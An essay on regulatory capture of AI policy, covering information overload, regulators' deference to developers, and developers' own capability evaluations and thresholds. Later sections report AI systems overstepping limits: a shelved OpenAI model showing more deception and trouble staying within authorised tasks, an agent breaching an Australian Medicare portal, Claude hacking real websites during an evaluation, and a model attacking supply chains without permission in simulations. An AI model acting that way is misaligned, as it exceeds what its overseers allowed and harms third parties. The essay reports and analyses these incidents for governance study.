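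Turner's version shows why the idea is hard to apply. Many academic economists had the same faith in markets, so an official who held it might have been convinced by the economists' arguments. Carpenter and Moss's definition of capture also requires intent, and an intellectual fashion can spread without anyone intending it. Better evidence of capture would be that officials had heard only one side, or had kept the industry's view after evidence contradicted it.

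In AI, the comparable beliefs are that safety rules slow innovation and that regulation will let China take the lead. An official may have got these beliefs from companies, from a political party, or from thinking about the subject.

### Winning by volume

Information capture is easier to describe because it leaves written records. American agencies normally publish a proposed rule and invite comments, which they must consider before issuing the final version. Wagner (2010), in *Administrative Law, Filter Failure, and Information Capture*, argued that this procedure is seriously flawed because the law doesn't require submissions to be short, relevant or clear, a problem she called filter failure. Participants with money can send the agency far more technical material than they need to make their point, and the agency must still consider it.

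Suppose a proposed rule attracts 400 technical objections, and each takes ten staff hours to answer. Answering them all would take two people about a year of full-time work. If each objection costs $5,000 to produce, an industry coalition pays $2 million. At the same cost per reply, a campaign group with $50,000 can afford to answer ten. The agency has heard only from the industry on the other 390, and its staff are tired. Wagner writes that a participant doesn't need to convince its opponents, only to wear them down until they give in.

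Unlike older theories of capture, Wagner's account doesn't depend on weak or sympathetic officials, because a flood of information can overwhelm even staff who are determined to resist it. The flood can also be unplanned. Every participant may send too much because the procedure rewards it, and agencies sometimes bury their own decisions in detail. An unplanned flood would not meet Carpenter and Moss's requirement of intent, although it could harm the public just as much.

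Wagner developed the argument from the Environmental Protection Agency's rules on pollution and toxic substances. Frontier AI rules have mostly come from state legislatures, where legislators have no duty to consider every letter they receive. The theory applies better to the drafting of Europe's Code of Practice, which had many participants, and it would apply to any federal agency that Congress told to write detailed AI rules. Wagner also expects public interest groups to drop out when they can't explain the issue vividly to donors or the press. Groups worried about AI catastrophes have had less trouble with that, as Public First's funding shows.

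### When an honest regulator defers

A shortage of independent knowledge can bias a rule even if nobody floods the agency with information. After the 2008 financial crisis, some reformers wanted to break up the big banks, while their opponents wanted government to stay out. Congress took a middle course with the Dodd-Frank Act, which left the industry's structure alone and gave regulators more powers and capacity to watch it. *Complexity, Capacity, and Capture* (McCarty, 2013) starts from that choice. The middle course depends on regulators understanding what they are watching, and in a complex field they may be able to learn this only from the industry.

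A simple model shows what an honest regulator would do in that position. The strictness of a rule is measured as a number. The regulator doesn't know the right rule, but it has an unbiased estimate with error variance s², so the estimate is typically off by about s. The firm knows the right rule and would prefer one that is laxer by b. The harm to the public is the square of the distance between the actual rule and the right one, so a rule that is twice as far off does four times the harm.

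If the regulator accepts the firm's proposal, the rule is always too lax by b and the harm is b². If it ignores the firm and uses its own estimate, the harm averages s². An honest regulator therefore defers to the firm whenever b is smaller than s. In the table, b is 3.

| Regulator's typical error (s) | Average harm if it decides alone (s²) | Harm if it defers (b²) | Best choice | Resulting rule |
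|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 16 | 9 | Defer | Always 3 too lax |
| 3.5 | 12.25 | 9 | Defer | Always 3 too lax |
| 2 | 4 | 9 | Decide alone | Right on average, typically wrong by 2 |

When s is 4, an honest regulator defers to the firm even though it knows the firm is biased. Deferring leaves the public better off, because the harm is 9, compared with 16 if the regulator relied on its own judgement. To an outsider, this would look just like favouritism, because the firm gets exactly what it asks for every time. If in-house expertise cuts s to 2, the regulator stops deferring and the harm falls from 9 to 4.

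In the middle row, cutting s from 4 to 3.5 makes the regulator better informed but doesn't change the rule, because deferring is still the better choice. The public gains only after s falls below 3. A legislature might hire a few specialists, see no difference in the rules and wrongly conclude that expertise doesn't matter.

The model rests on several strong assumptions, and some of them fit frontier AI badly:

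- The firm knows the right rule. Developers are often unsure themselves, as Anthropic admitted when it commented on SB 1047. If the firm's own typical error is 3, deferring costs 9 for its bias plus 9 for its mistakes. The total of 18 is worse than the 16 from deciding alone.
- Every firm wants the same thing. When firms disagree, officials can use one to check another, as they could when OpenAI and the trade groups made opposite requests about small developers. They can't do this where all the firms have the same interest.
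- A rule that is too lax does as much harm as one that is equally too strict. Someone who thinks that lax rules risk a catastrophe should be less willing to defer, because every error from deferring is in the lax direction.
- The regulator must either accept the firm's proposal or ignore it.

The last assumption is hard to escape, even for a regulator that knows the firm's bias. If the regulator added 3 to whatever the firm proposed, the firm would expect this and ask for something laxer still. In *Strategic Information Transmission* (1982), which McCarty cites, Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel found that a biased expert whose claims nobody can check can communicate only in vague terms, and that the terms get vaguer as the bias grows.

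Their method gives a precise answer if every value in the regulator's range is equally likely. With b at 3 and s at 4, the firm can believably say only that the right rule is at the very strict end of the range, which is true about 7% of the time, or that it is somewhere else. A regulator that listens to this and then decides for itself suffers an average harm of 13, compared with 16 if it ignores the firm and 9 if it defers to it. The firm is believable when it admits something against its interest, but most of its other advice is not worth much unless someone can check it.

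McCarty's *The regulation and self-regulation of a complex industry* (2017) models a legislature deciding whether to give an agency power over a firm. The agency can learn about the policy area only by watching how the firm regulates itself. The more complex the policy, the closer the outcome is to what the firm wants. When the agency and the firm want different things, the firm puts less effort into regulating itself because it fears that the agency will use the results against it. An AI developer has the same worry if testing for a dangerous ability would give officials the evidence they need to restrict its model.

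A regulator hostile to the industry may learn less from it. Reiss (2014), a legal scholar, points out that firms share information more willingly with a friendly regulator, and thinks the word "capture" hides the benefits of close relationships. Tai (2016), in *Regulatory capture and quality*, used a formal model in which an industry can sway an official partly by producing useful research, so it has less reason to do the research if the official can't be persuaded. Tai (2019), in *Harnessing Industry Influence*, concluded that insulating regulators brings policy closer to the public's wishes but leaves them with less information.

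These arguments explain why some influence is worth tolerating, but they don't show that the present amount is right. Deference can also perpetuate itself. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) considers a system in which each developer argues in a structured document that its model is safe, and officials review the argument instead of specifying precautions. This makes sense because developers know more, but the paper warns that officials who don't specify precautions may build less expertise. In the model, that would keep s at 4. The economist Mark Calabria argues for simpler rules, because special interests have the most influence where officials need the industry's help to understand the subject.

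### What experts said about AI companies

The best-known study of these mechanisms in AI is the set of interviews that Wei and colleagues conducted in January and February 2024, for 40 to 60 minutes each. They counted how many interviews treated each mechanism as important:

| Mechanism | Interviews (of 17) |
|---|---|
| Agenda-setting | 15 |
| Direct advocacy | 13 |
| Influence through academic research | 10 |
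| Information management | 9 |
| Status | 7 |
| Influence through the media | 7 |
| Information overload | 1 |

Agenda-setting means influencing which problems officials discuss and in what terms. The interviewees described companies telling policymakers that regulation would mean losing an "arms race" with China, or that safety and innovation were opposites. Companies also hosted workshops on which risks mattered, and set default standards by publishing their own. Some steered conversations into engineering details. One interviewee compared this to arguing with the military about its own statistics, where critics feel they have lost, whatever the merits, because the military will always know more of the numbers.

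Information management means choosing what to reveal. Interviewees said that OpenAI had published less about GPT-4 than about its earlier models, that companies wouldn't say what was in their training data, and that they advertised their most responsible uses of AI. A former congressional staffer described similar behavior by a cryptocurrency exchange, which had hired former senior officials to testify. The officials mixed helpful information with points that suited the company.

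Only one interviewee raised information overload, the concern closest to Wagner's theory, citing the large number of industry comments on a voluntary risk framework. In early 2024, experts were much more worried about companies defining the debate or withholding facts than about companies submitting too much information.

Wei and colleagues chose interviewees by expertise, availability and referral, so the counts can't be generalized to all AI policy experts. They didn't approach anyone then working for a company that develops general-purpose models, the people most likely to dispute the answers. They also showed interviewees a table of possible mechanisms before asking which mattered, which may have prompted some answers. The interviews took place before any American state had passed a frontier AI law. Nearly all the interviewees (15) thought agenda-setting was important, but this count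 doesn't measure how much agenda-setting changed any policy. Most did not think US policy on general-purpose AI was captured at the time, although many were concerned about how much influence the industry had.

### Capture in the news

Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026), in *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, tried to count mechanisms of regulatory capture in published reporting. They listed 27 mechanisms in five categories, drawing on earlier research and their own discussions. Two researchers then read each of 100 news articles and marked which mechanisms appeared. They found 249 instances in 89 of the articles. The most common categories were attempts to shape public discussion and the evasion or strained reading of existing laws on competition, privacy, copyright and labour. Forty-nine articles contained a narrative that justified the industry's position, most often that regulation stifles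 innovation (16 articles) or is needless red tape (15).

The articles came from two sources. The team picked 25 at random from 100 its members had collected while following the subject. The other 75 were Reuters reports from three periods between October 2023 and March 2025, around the final negotiations on the EU's AI Act and three international AI summits. Lobbying appeared in 40% of the first group and 3% of the second, and the revolving door in 24% and 5%. How often a mechanism appears therefore depends heavily on who chose the articles. It also depends on what reporters can see, and they can't see most private meetings.

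The coding involved a lot of judgement. Before discussing their answers, the two readers had marked exactly the same mechanisms in 21 articles, some of the same in 44 and none of the same in 35. They then discussed the differences and dropped any mechanisms they couldn't agree on. This is a normal way to code difficult texts, but another team could easily get a total other than 249.

Birhane and colleagues say they did not try to measure how much capture occurs or what causes it. Many of their mechanisms would not count as capture on their own, because the articles don't establish that a rule changed or that the public lost. The list includes "hyping technologies" and "playing victim", which means complaining in public about unfair rules. A company that complains about a rule may be right. One category covers governments that adopt the industry's framing, but a minister who worries about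 competitiveness may have come to that view independently. The study is useful as a catalogue of tactics to look for, but its total of 249 is weak evidence of how often those tactics work.

### Who brings evidence to federal agencies

Public comments allow a more direct test of the idea that companies dominate the information officials receive. Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (*Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, 2026) examined 40 sets of comments that ten US agencies had collected on AI proposals and requests for information. They removed very short submissions and mass campaigns, leaving 2,664 of 13,698 comments. They then used a language model to extract every source the comments cited, and checked its output against documents they had marked by hand. The table compares comments of equal length.

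| Type of commenter | Sources cited, relative to businesses |
|---|---|
| Universities | 2.40 times as many |
| Civil society organisations | 2.32 times |
| Government bodies | 2.15 times |
| Trade associations and coalitions | 1.67 times |
| Businesses | 1 |
| Individuals | 0.62 times |

Businesses submitted 709 of the comments, more than any other group, but they mostly cited websites. Universities cited research articles at about eight times the rate of businesses. About half of the business comments cited the company's own work, but this was no more common than among other groups once chance was taken into account. Just 38 organisations of several types made 55% of all self-citations, and 13 of them were civil society groups.

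This is evidence against information capture through public comments, at least in the form Wagner described. Even the mass campaigns don't fit the theory well, since the near-identical letters that Tran and colleagues reproduce came from animators complaining that OpenAI and Google had used their work without consent. Citations also seem to be the right thing to look at, because former Environmental Protection Agency officials said in an earlier survey that they valued comments containing data and technical recommendations.

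The finding doesn't fully clear the industry. Trade associations, which represent companies, cited more sources than companies did, especially laws and government documents, so the industry may divide the work between them. The study counted sources without assessing their quality or whether they changed an official's mind, and many of the proposals never became rules. More importantly, the information that matters most in the deference model is what only the developer knows, such as how a model behaved in unpublished tests, and a company can share that in a meeting without citing anything.

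Tran and colleagues also see a conflict between companies' frequent calls for "evidence-based" policy and how little evidence the companies cite. They suggest the calls may be partly a way to delay regulation. That is possible, but a low citation rate is weak evidence of that motive, since a company may cite little because it is describing its own products.

### Safety research as a reason to wait

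Yew and Judge (2025) argue in *Anti-Regulatory AI* that technical safety work can shift oversight from binding law to voluntary standards. They borrow a distinction from the legal scholar Tim Wu, who wrote in 2003 that people can reduce a law's burden on them either by avoiding the law or by changing it. Wu saw lobbying as the main way to change a law, and Yew and Judge add technology as another. In their account, releasing a model openly, testing it for dangerous abilities and training it to behave well can all persuade officials to ask less of the company.

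Their main example is the capability evaluation, and the argument runs as follows:

1. Companies promise that if a test finds a dangerous ability, they will add certain safeguards.
2. They describe the tests as rigorous, so officials can rely on the promises.
3. They also describe the science of testing as new, so officials should fund more research and not write it into law yet. OpenAI called the science "nascent" in 2023, and Amodei wrote in 2024 that this was a reason not to legislate "too prescriptively, too early".
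4. Governments and universities join the research, which makes the tests look more authoritative and the voluntary promises look more adequate.

Yew and Judge compare the result to credit rating before the 2008 crisis, when banks paid the agencies that rated their bonds. They want officials to consider that a test can both protect people and help a company avoid a law.

Steps 2 and 3 can both be true. A test can show convincingly that a model helps amateurs make a pathogen, even though nobody knows how to prove that a model is safe or which safeguards are enough. That uncertainty is a reason for a flexible legal duty, such as the one Anthropic proposed for SB 1047, rather than reliance on voluntary promises.

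Later events also count against the paper's stronger reading, since voluntary promises did not prevent binding laws in California, New York and Illinois. But the promises did shape those laws, each of which adopted the industry's idea of a safety framework and left companies to write their own. One expert Wei and colleagues interviewed had predicted something like this, saying that companies' announcements essentially set the agenda for regulation.

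In an experiment reported in *Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation*, Malhotra, Monin and Tomz (2017) told voters, environmental activists and government officials about companies' voluntary environmental programmes. Fairly modest programmes reduced all three groups' support for strict rules, but only when nearly every company in the industry had joined. Meta's refusal to sign the European Code may therefore have weakened the case for relying on voluntary promises in AI. The experiment measured what people said they wanted, which may differ from how a legislature votes.

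Yew and Judge rely mostly on public statements, so they can show that companies made an argument but seldom that it worked. Their best example is openly released models. Google asked the EU to exempt open-source software from the AI Act, and the final Act exempts much of it. But start-ups and independent programmers wanted the same exemption, so Google's request alone doesn't show who persuaded the legislators.

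### Which risks get attention

The deference model takes the regulatory question as given, such as how strictly to regulate help with biological weapons. Agenda-setting happens earlier, when officials decide which harms the law should cover. Frontier AI laws deal mainly with catastrophes involving weapons of mass destruction, major cyberattacks and loss of control over AI systems. The companies' own frameworks cover much the same risks, and Anthropic published its first in 2023, before any of the laws.

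Company frameworks and government rules may list similar dangers because both drew on a shared source, not because companies chose the list. Academics and campaigners had worried about these dangers for years, and some of them went on to write the frameworks, advise legislators or work in government. Companies probably had more influence on the method of testing for particular abilities and setting a threshold for each than on which dangers were listed.

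Critics suspect that the emphasis on catastrophes helps the industry by drawing attention away from harms that would be expensive to fix now. A researcher on AI ethics told Wei and colleagues that the focus on generated text and images lets police, military and surveillance uses go unnoticed, and that companies present such uses as someone else's responsibility. Birhane and colleagues found that the laws companies most often evaded or strained were those on privacy, copyright, competition and labour, which have little place in the frontier AI statutes.

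How the industry behaved in 2024 is hard to reconcile with the suspicion that companies steered legislators towards catastrophes because such laws would cost them nothing. Companies with that motive should have welcomed SB 1047, which applied only to a narrow class of advanced models. But the AI Now Institute's *Recasting Regulation as a Barrier to Innovation*, which complains that the US government had agreed to regulate AI in step with industry expertise, also records that large parts of the industry fought the bill. Anthropic's cautious support for it fits the suspicion better than the opposition of Meta and OpenAI does. Attention to one kind of harm also doesn't have to exclude another. In the same session, California passed a separate law requiring developers of generative AI to publish summaries of their training data.

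Companies can also narrow the discussion of present-day harms. Wei and colleagues heard that companies treat demographic diversity in generated images as the main measure of ethical AI. This diversity is easy to measure and fairly cheap to improve, but the measure does not cover effects on jobs or surveillance. A company that chooses the measure has less need to influence the rule, because it already knows how to meet the standard.

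Groups outside the AI industry would also like to influence which risks regulators focus on. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) argues that a central AI regulator would face pressure from every established group that AI threatens, including lawyers, schools, health care providers and media companies. These groups have good reasons to worry about jobs and copyright, but they also have a financial interest in having officials share those worries. Shifting attention away from catastrophic risks would therefore not necessarily bring policy closer to the public interest.

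Researchers have no agreed neutral agenda to use as a baseline for measuring industry's influence. Wei and colleagues' interviewees named 14 different goals for AI regulation. Researchers can still trace a particular risk through successive drafts and see whether it was dropped after companies objected. Large-scale discrimination, which the European Code's drafters made optional, is the clearest case by that test. The drafters had a legal reason of their own, though, so it is less clear who narrowed the agenda than that it was narrowed.

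## Regulators' reliance on developers' own evaluations and threat models

Regulators of frontier AI often need to know whether a model can do something dangerous. Developers define the danger levels, choose the tests and judge the results, and officials mostly read their conclusions. These conclusions can favour a company even if it is honest, because reaching them involves a series of choices that honest people could make either way.

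### One biology judgement from start to finish

On 9 November 2026 Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.2 and Claude Fable 5.2, two versions of the same underlying model. Fable has strong biology and cybersecurity safeguards and is open to everyone, while organisations have to apply for Mythos, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). The company had to judge whether the model crossed either of its two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. The lower threshold, CB-1, concerns significant help with known weapons for people with basic technical training, and the higher, CB-2, concerns new weapons. Anthropic already treated its recent models as having CB-1 abilities, and concluded that Mythos 5.2 had not reached CB-2.

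Anthropic had reached the same conclusion about the previous version, Mythos 5.1. The system card, the safety report it published with that model, describes the method in detail. Anthropic made the final decision at every step, though outside experts supplied some of the evidence.

| Step | What Anthropic decided | What an outsider can check |
|---|---|---|
| Threat model | A well-funded team uses the model in place of a world-leading specialist to develop a new weapon | Whether the scenario leaves out other routes to the same harm |
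| Threshold | The model must be able to stand in for that specialist from design to deployment | The wording and its history |
| Tests | Experts probing the model for harmful help, a team exercise, and automated tasks | Descriptions of the tests, but few of the tasks themselves |
| Effort | On one automated task, two hours and a million tokens (the small pieces of text a model processes) | The budgets that Anthropic reports |
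| Verdict | Not crossed, because the model lacked original ideas and sound judgement | Whether the reported scores support it |
| Publication | A system card with each release, and a redacted risk report covering all models from time to time | Only what Anthropic includes |

Threat models tend to cover the dangers their writers know best. The CB-2 scenario doesn't cover a model that helps a weapons team in other ways, such as making its ordinary specialists much faster. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, Mowshowitz considers the CB-2 scenario a reasonable main scenario but worries about looking at nothing else. He also finds it odd that the risk report leaves cyberattacks out of its core threat models. Anthropic does test for them and publishes the results in its system cards. The Frontier Model Forum, the developers' industry body, reports in *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks*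 (2026) that every member's framework treats advanced cyber threats as a key risk.

Anthropic revised the CB-2 threshold on 26 May 2026. The earlier wording concerned help for "moderately resourced expert-backed teams", according to *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification*, a record on ConductAtlas, a site that tracks changes to companies' terms. The new wording requires the model to replace a world-leading specialist. A model could save an expert team a lot of time without replacing anyone, so the new threshold looks harder to reach. Anthropic described the change as a clarification and wrote in its changelog that the new threshold would "better track the threat model of concern" (Anthropic, 2026).

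Two days later Anthropic released another model, Claude Opus 4.8. The timing doesn't show that Opus 4.8 would have crossed the old threshold, and a company that never corrected its definitions would test for the wrong thing. But people about to release a model will more easily find flaws in a threshold that stands in their way. Mowshowitz expects any leading developer to adjust a threshold that a model crosses harmlessly, and to treat a clearly risky model as having crossed one even if it technically had not. He thinks companies should need much stronger reasons than they now do to change a rule while a decision under it is pending.

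Anthropic ran most of its evaluations of Mythos 5.1 in-house. One exercise, with the Frontier Design Group, paired each of five biologists with an expert in using AI models and asked the teams to devise a defence against an engineered crop disease. Two of the biologists were plant disease specialists and three were general microbiologists. The specialists' teams scored slightly higher overall, but the graders could not reliably tell the two kinds of submission apart, and the best generalist team beat one specialist team on every measure. This is evidence that the model can supply missing expertise. It doesn't settle whether the model meets the CB-2 threshold, which refers to the few world-leading experts, because the specialists in the exercise were not in that group.

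Other results pointed the other way. Biologists who tried to extract harmful help gave the model a median score of 2 out of 4, meaning it saved an expert meaningful time. Two of the three chemists compared it to a knowledgeable expert, and the third gave it zero. Staff scientists who tried to design a dangerous agent with its help produced plans that reviewers rated only marginally feasible. No expert has yet given a model the top score, which means insight equal to that of a world-leading specialist.

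Three chemists are too few to rule much out. If one chemist in five would have given the model the top score, a randomly chosen panel of three would include no such chemist 51% of the time, compared with 11% for a panel of ten. *Review of the CB risk determination*, an outside analysis posted on the forum LessWrong, also criticised the small number of experts, though it agreed that Mythos 5.1 probably fell short of CB-2.

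The same review questioned whether Anthropic's tests had drawn out the model's full abilities. In one automated task, Anthropic compared RNA sequences designed by the model with those of 57 people, who could spend up to three hours on the task. The reviewers estimated that the people had 2 to 10 times the model's resources. Models often do better on hard problems when given more resources, so the comparison may understate what this one can do, though the reviewers could not be certain. Anthropic had disclosed a similar problem in October 2024, when it said that some of its tests had lacked basic techniques such as letting a model try several times and keeping the best answer, though it thought the risk of having substantially underestimated a model's abilities was low.

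Small choices in how a test is run add up. Suppose a model would score 100 at its best, and the danger threshold is 80. If the time limit, the number of attempts, the instructions and the grading each lower its score by 10%, it scores 66. Each choice might look reasonable on its own. Testers also have less reason to look for mistakes after a reassuring result than after an alarming one, particularly when a release date is near.

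Graders estimated that people without the model would have needed 15 working days to reproduce the teams' Mythos 5.2 submissions, up from 8.4 for those made with Opus 5.5. Of 32 participants, 27 said they could not have finished the task in the 16 hours allowed without Mythos 5.2. But no submission scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, agreed that the model was still below CB-2, but wanted Anthropic to clarify what higher number would have triggered the threshold. He doubted that the method would catch a sudden jump in ability before it happened.

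Anthropic seems to judge its models against a list of weaknesses instead of a score. Its *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5.5 reports that the model had not improved on several of the failings the company considered disqualifying in Mythos 5.1. A model can therefore get better at nearly everything and stay below the threshold as long as some of its weaknesses remain. That may be the right test, since a specialist's judgement is hard to replace, but it depends heavily on the people who decide whether a weakness still matters.

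The same difficulty arises with Anthropic's threshold for AI that speeds up AI research. The company looks for a sustained doubling of its own pace of progress, and decided that Mythos 5.2 had not caused one. Mowshowitz disagreed, citing an estimate by METR, an independent evaluation group, that AI was accelerating research inside Anthropic about 1.9-fold and perhaps as much as threefold. Because that estimate is so close to a doubling, the verdict depends on which quantity has to double. Anthropic said in April that it meant the rate of progress in AI capabilities, not researchers' productivity. It had already acknowledged in February that ruling this threshold out was becoming harder and required more subjective assessments than it would like.

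Outsiders mostly see the result as a published summary. Anthropic gave third parties a near-final version of Mythos 5.1 to assess some other risks, but disclosed no outside assessment of the model's biology risks. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in the company, may ask for an external review of the risk reports and must approve the reviewers Anthropic selects. It had not asked for a review by the August 2026 report. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) contains procedures for choosing reviewers and giving them access.

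Reviewers with access do find problems. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* argues that Anthropic's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research. One of METR's objections was that Anthropic relied on a staff survey that was too small and too loosely worded to provide much evidence about risk.

Other problems come to light only because the company reports them. Anthropic disclosed in its August report that its filters against biological weapons had been off for 133 million conversations with contractors over eleven months, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. Anthropic was candid in disclosing this, but for those eleven months anyone reading its published safeguards would have overestimated its protections.

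The case for calling any of this capture is weak. Reviewers who criticised the method, and had no reason to flatter the company, agreed with the conclusion on CB-2. Anthropic also applied tighter biology safeguards to Mythos 5.1 than a model below that threshold needed, so it had less to gain from a biased conclusion. The episode does show how much a regulator would have to take on trust if a future conclusion were wrong.

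### What regulators can demand

Most of the laws give officials a right to documents and reports. Few of them give officials a right to the model.

| Jurisdiction | What developers must provide | Outside check on the developer's tests |
|---|---|---|
| California (SB 53) | Published framework, summaries of risk assessments, incident reports within 15 days | None required |
| New York (RAISE Act, from January 2027) | Published framework, incident reports within 72 hours | None required |
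| Illinois (SB 315) | Similar disclosures | Annual independent audits from 2028 |
| European Union | Documents on request, incident reports, and a report on each of the riskiest models | Independent evaluators for the riskiest models, with exceptions, and the Commission's own evaluations |
| Britain | Nothing compulsory | The AI Security Institute (AISI) tests models if the company agrees |
| United States, federal | Nothing compulsory | CAISI and the cyber programme test models if the company agrees |

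California's law penalises large developers that don't follow their own frameworks, but the state doesn't set the thresholds in them. A company that materially changes its framework has to publish the new version and a justification within 30 days, but it doesn't need permission.

Anthropic's Frontier Compliance Framework, which is meant to meet its duties under SB 53 and the European Code of Practice, defines CB-1 and CB-2 the same way as its voluntary policy. California would therefore be enforcing Anthropic's own definitions, and if the company narrowed them, it would also narrow its legal duty.

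Developers can weaken their commitments as well as their definitions. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, from the AI policy research centre GovAI, reports that Anthropic turned some of its own commitments into recommendations for the whole industry when it rewrote its voluntary policy in February 2026. One is that developers at certain thresholds give a "strong argument" that catastrophic harm won't become significantly more likely. Anthropic promises to promote this recommendation, but does not commit to following it regardless of what its competitors do. It still commits unconditionally to some safeguards, such as filters and security controls for models that reach its biology thresholds. A law that penalises companies for breaking their frameworks gives them a reason to promise less, whether or not that influenced this rewrite.

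There is a respectable argument for writing AI safety laws as broad principles, such as a duty to make systems safe, instead of specific rules, such as a required testing protocol. *From Principles to Rules* (Schuett, Anderljung et al., 2024) argues that rules are easier to enforce but go out of date and encourage box-ticking. It recommends starting mostly with principles, because the risks change quickly, safety practices are immature, and regulators are better at judging a company's practices than at prescribing them.

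The recommendation also assumed that developers' incentives differ from the public's and that regulators lack expertise, so it called for close oversight by regulators and third parties and for urgently building up regulators' abilities. California and New York adopted the flexible duties but did not require anyone to check the tests. Illinois will have auditors, but if they check only whether a company followed its own framework, a weak framework could pass.

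The European Commission has the strongest powers. Under the AI Act, it can demand documents from developers. If those are not enough, or to investigate a systemic risk, it can evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. It can require access to the model, including its source code, and fine a company that refuses. It can also order a company to reduce a risk or withdraw a model.

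Under the Code, each signatory still defines its own levels of risk and decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable, but it must justify both to the Commission's AI Office, which sees more than the public does. Unlike California, the Commission doesn't have to accept these justifications. Whether it uses that power depends on its having staff who can run the tests.

### A government test of OpenAI's cyber rating

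The top danger level in OpenAI's safety framework is "Critical". A model reaches it in cybersecurity if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended real systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out a novel attack on a hardened target from a general instruction. In August 2026 OpenAI announced that it could not rule out its forthcoming Astra model reaching this level. It later rated GPT-6 Astra Critical, the first of its models to get that rating, according to SecurityWeek's *OpenAI’s Astra Becomes First Model to Cross Critical Cybersecurity Threshold*.

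AISI then ran its own test on Zero Energy, its hardest simulated company network, which it spent five months building with the security firm SpecterOps. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reviewed the design. Earlier AISI networks contained a deliberate weakness for the model to find, but this one did not. GPT-6.2 Astra broke in on all 12 attempts and GPT-6 Astra on all 11 that finished, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time, according to *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026).

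| Model | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 15.4 hours | $168 |

AISI concluded that the results supported OpenAI's Critical rating for both models, but the results have limits as a forecast of real attacks. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) points out that AISI tested the models with their safeguards off, that nobody was defending the network, and that a setup error gave the models extra access at the start.

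This is the best evidence so far that a government body can check a developer's rating with its own test. The check worked in both directions, because GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had not rated Critical, also failed AISI's test. AISI has also published unfavorable findings about OpenAI's models. On 28 September it reported that in simulations GPT-6 Astra attacked software supply chains without permission more often than OpenAI's earlier models had. OpenAI still gave AISI a pre-release version of GPT-6.2 Astra six weeks later, so the criticism did not end its access.

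AISI tested GPT-6.2 Astra for four days in November and published its results on 1 December, about two weeks after OpenAI released the model. OpenAI had already announced the highest rating, so AISI was confirming an admission, using the company's definition of Critical. The test is therefore less informative about cases where a company underrates a model, which is the error regulators have most reason to fear. If AISI had disagreed with the rating, it could have told OpenAI and the public but could not have stopped the release.

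The choice of test also matters for government testers. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by Irregular, a company that evaluates AI models' security skills, reported that GPT-6 Astra solved 39% of its hard challenges, up from 17% for GPT-5.6 Sol, but that neither model solved any in its top "Elite" category. Irregular's results alone would suggest that the model had a long way to go, while AISI's alone would suggest that it had run out of tests. Both are consistent with a sharp rise in ability. AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, had expected Zero Energy to remain unsolved for much longer.

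### A shelved model and a late disclosure

In September 2026 OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. The company's safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model fell short of its standards in alignment tests, which examine whether a model behaves as its developers intend. The Wall Street Journal reported that the model showed more deception and had more trouble staying within authorised tasks, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026).

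OpenAI gave up a release because of its own test results, which counts against the view that developers' tests are only for show. It is weaker evidence about regulation, because no official made the decision and nobody outside the company knows how far below the standard the model fell or whether other models passed narrowly. OpenAI also had commercial reasons to be careful, since customers don't want an agent that deceives them or exceeds its instructions. A company can be strict when its interests match the public's, but dangers that customers would never notice are harder for a regulator to deal with.

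In June 2026 an OpenAI agent breached a data portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, and the government learned of it only in September, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). The prime minister said the direct effects were minor but called the incident "completely unacceptable".

How badly this reflects on OpenAI depends on when the company found out. Developers can miss such things for a long time, and a reporting deadline can't help much while they don't know. Mowshowitz, drawing on Anthropic's August risk report, describes an evaluation in which Claude had unintended access to the internet 141,006 times, including three incidents in which it hacked real websites. Anthropic noticed only when events at OpenAI prompted a large review of old records.

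California's law might not have helped in any case. It defines a critical safety incident as one of four things: access to a model's weights that causes death or injury, harm from a catastrophic risk, loss of control that causes death or injury, or a model deceiving its developer to escape its controls in a way that materially raises catastrophic risk. A breach of a government portal with minor effects doesn't clearly fit any of these, though a regulator would want that kind of early warning.

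The late disclosure shows how much governments depend on developers, but it isn't evidence of capture on its own, because OpenAI could stay silent without breaking a rule. Evidence of capture would have to come from how the rule was made. California narrowed its clause on stolen weights after companies objected, which is one reason to ask who wanted the injury requirement elsewhere in the definition.

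### When banks measured their own risk

Financial regulators have relied on companies' own models for much longer. Since the late 1990s, international rules have let large banks use their own models to calculate how much capital they must hold against trading losses, and the Basel II agreement of 2004 extended this to loans. Capital is shareholders' money that absorbs losses, and banks usually want to hold less of it because it costs more than borrowing.

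Under Basel II, a bank multiplied each loan by a risk weight and held capital equal to 8% of the result. A €100 million loan with a risk weight of 50% required €4 million, and one with a weight of 25% required €2 million. A bank whose model halved its risk weights could therefore lend twice as much with the same capital.

Banks' own risk models tended to err in the banks' favour. *The Limits of Model-Based Regulation* (2016), by Markus Behn, Rainer Haselmann and Vikrant Vig, found that the estimates German banks gave regulators understated actual default rates on loans by 0.5 to 1 percentage points. The banks charged higher interest on those loans, which suggests that they knew about the extra risk. In 2013 the Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, which writes the international banking rules, published the results of an exercise in which 32 large banks assessed the same hypothetical loans.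 Their assessments differed enough to move some banks' capital ratios by up to 2 percentage points above or below a 10% benchmark.

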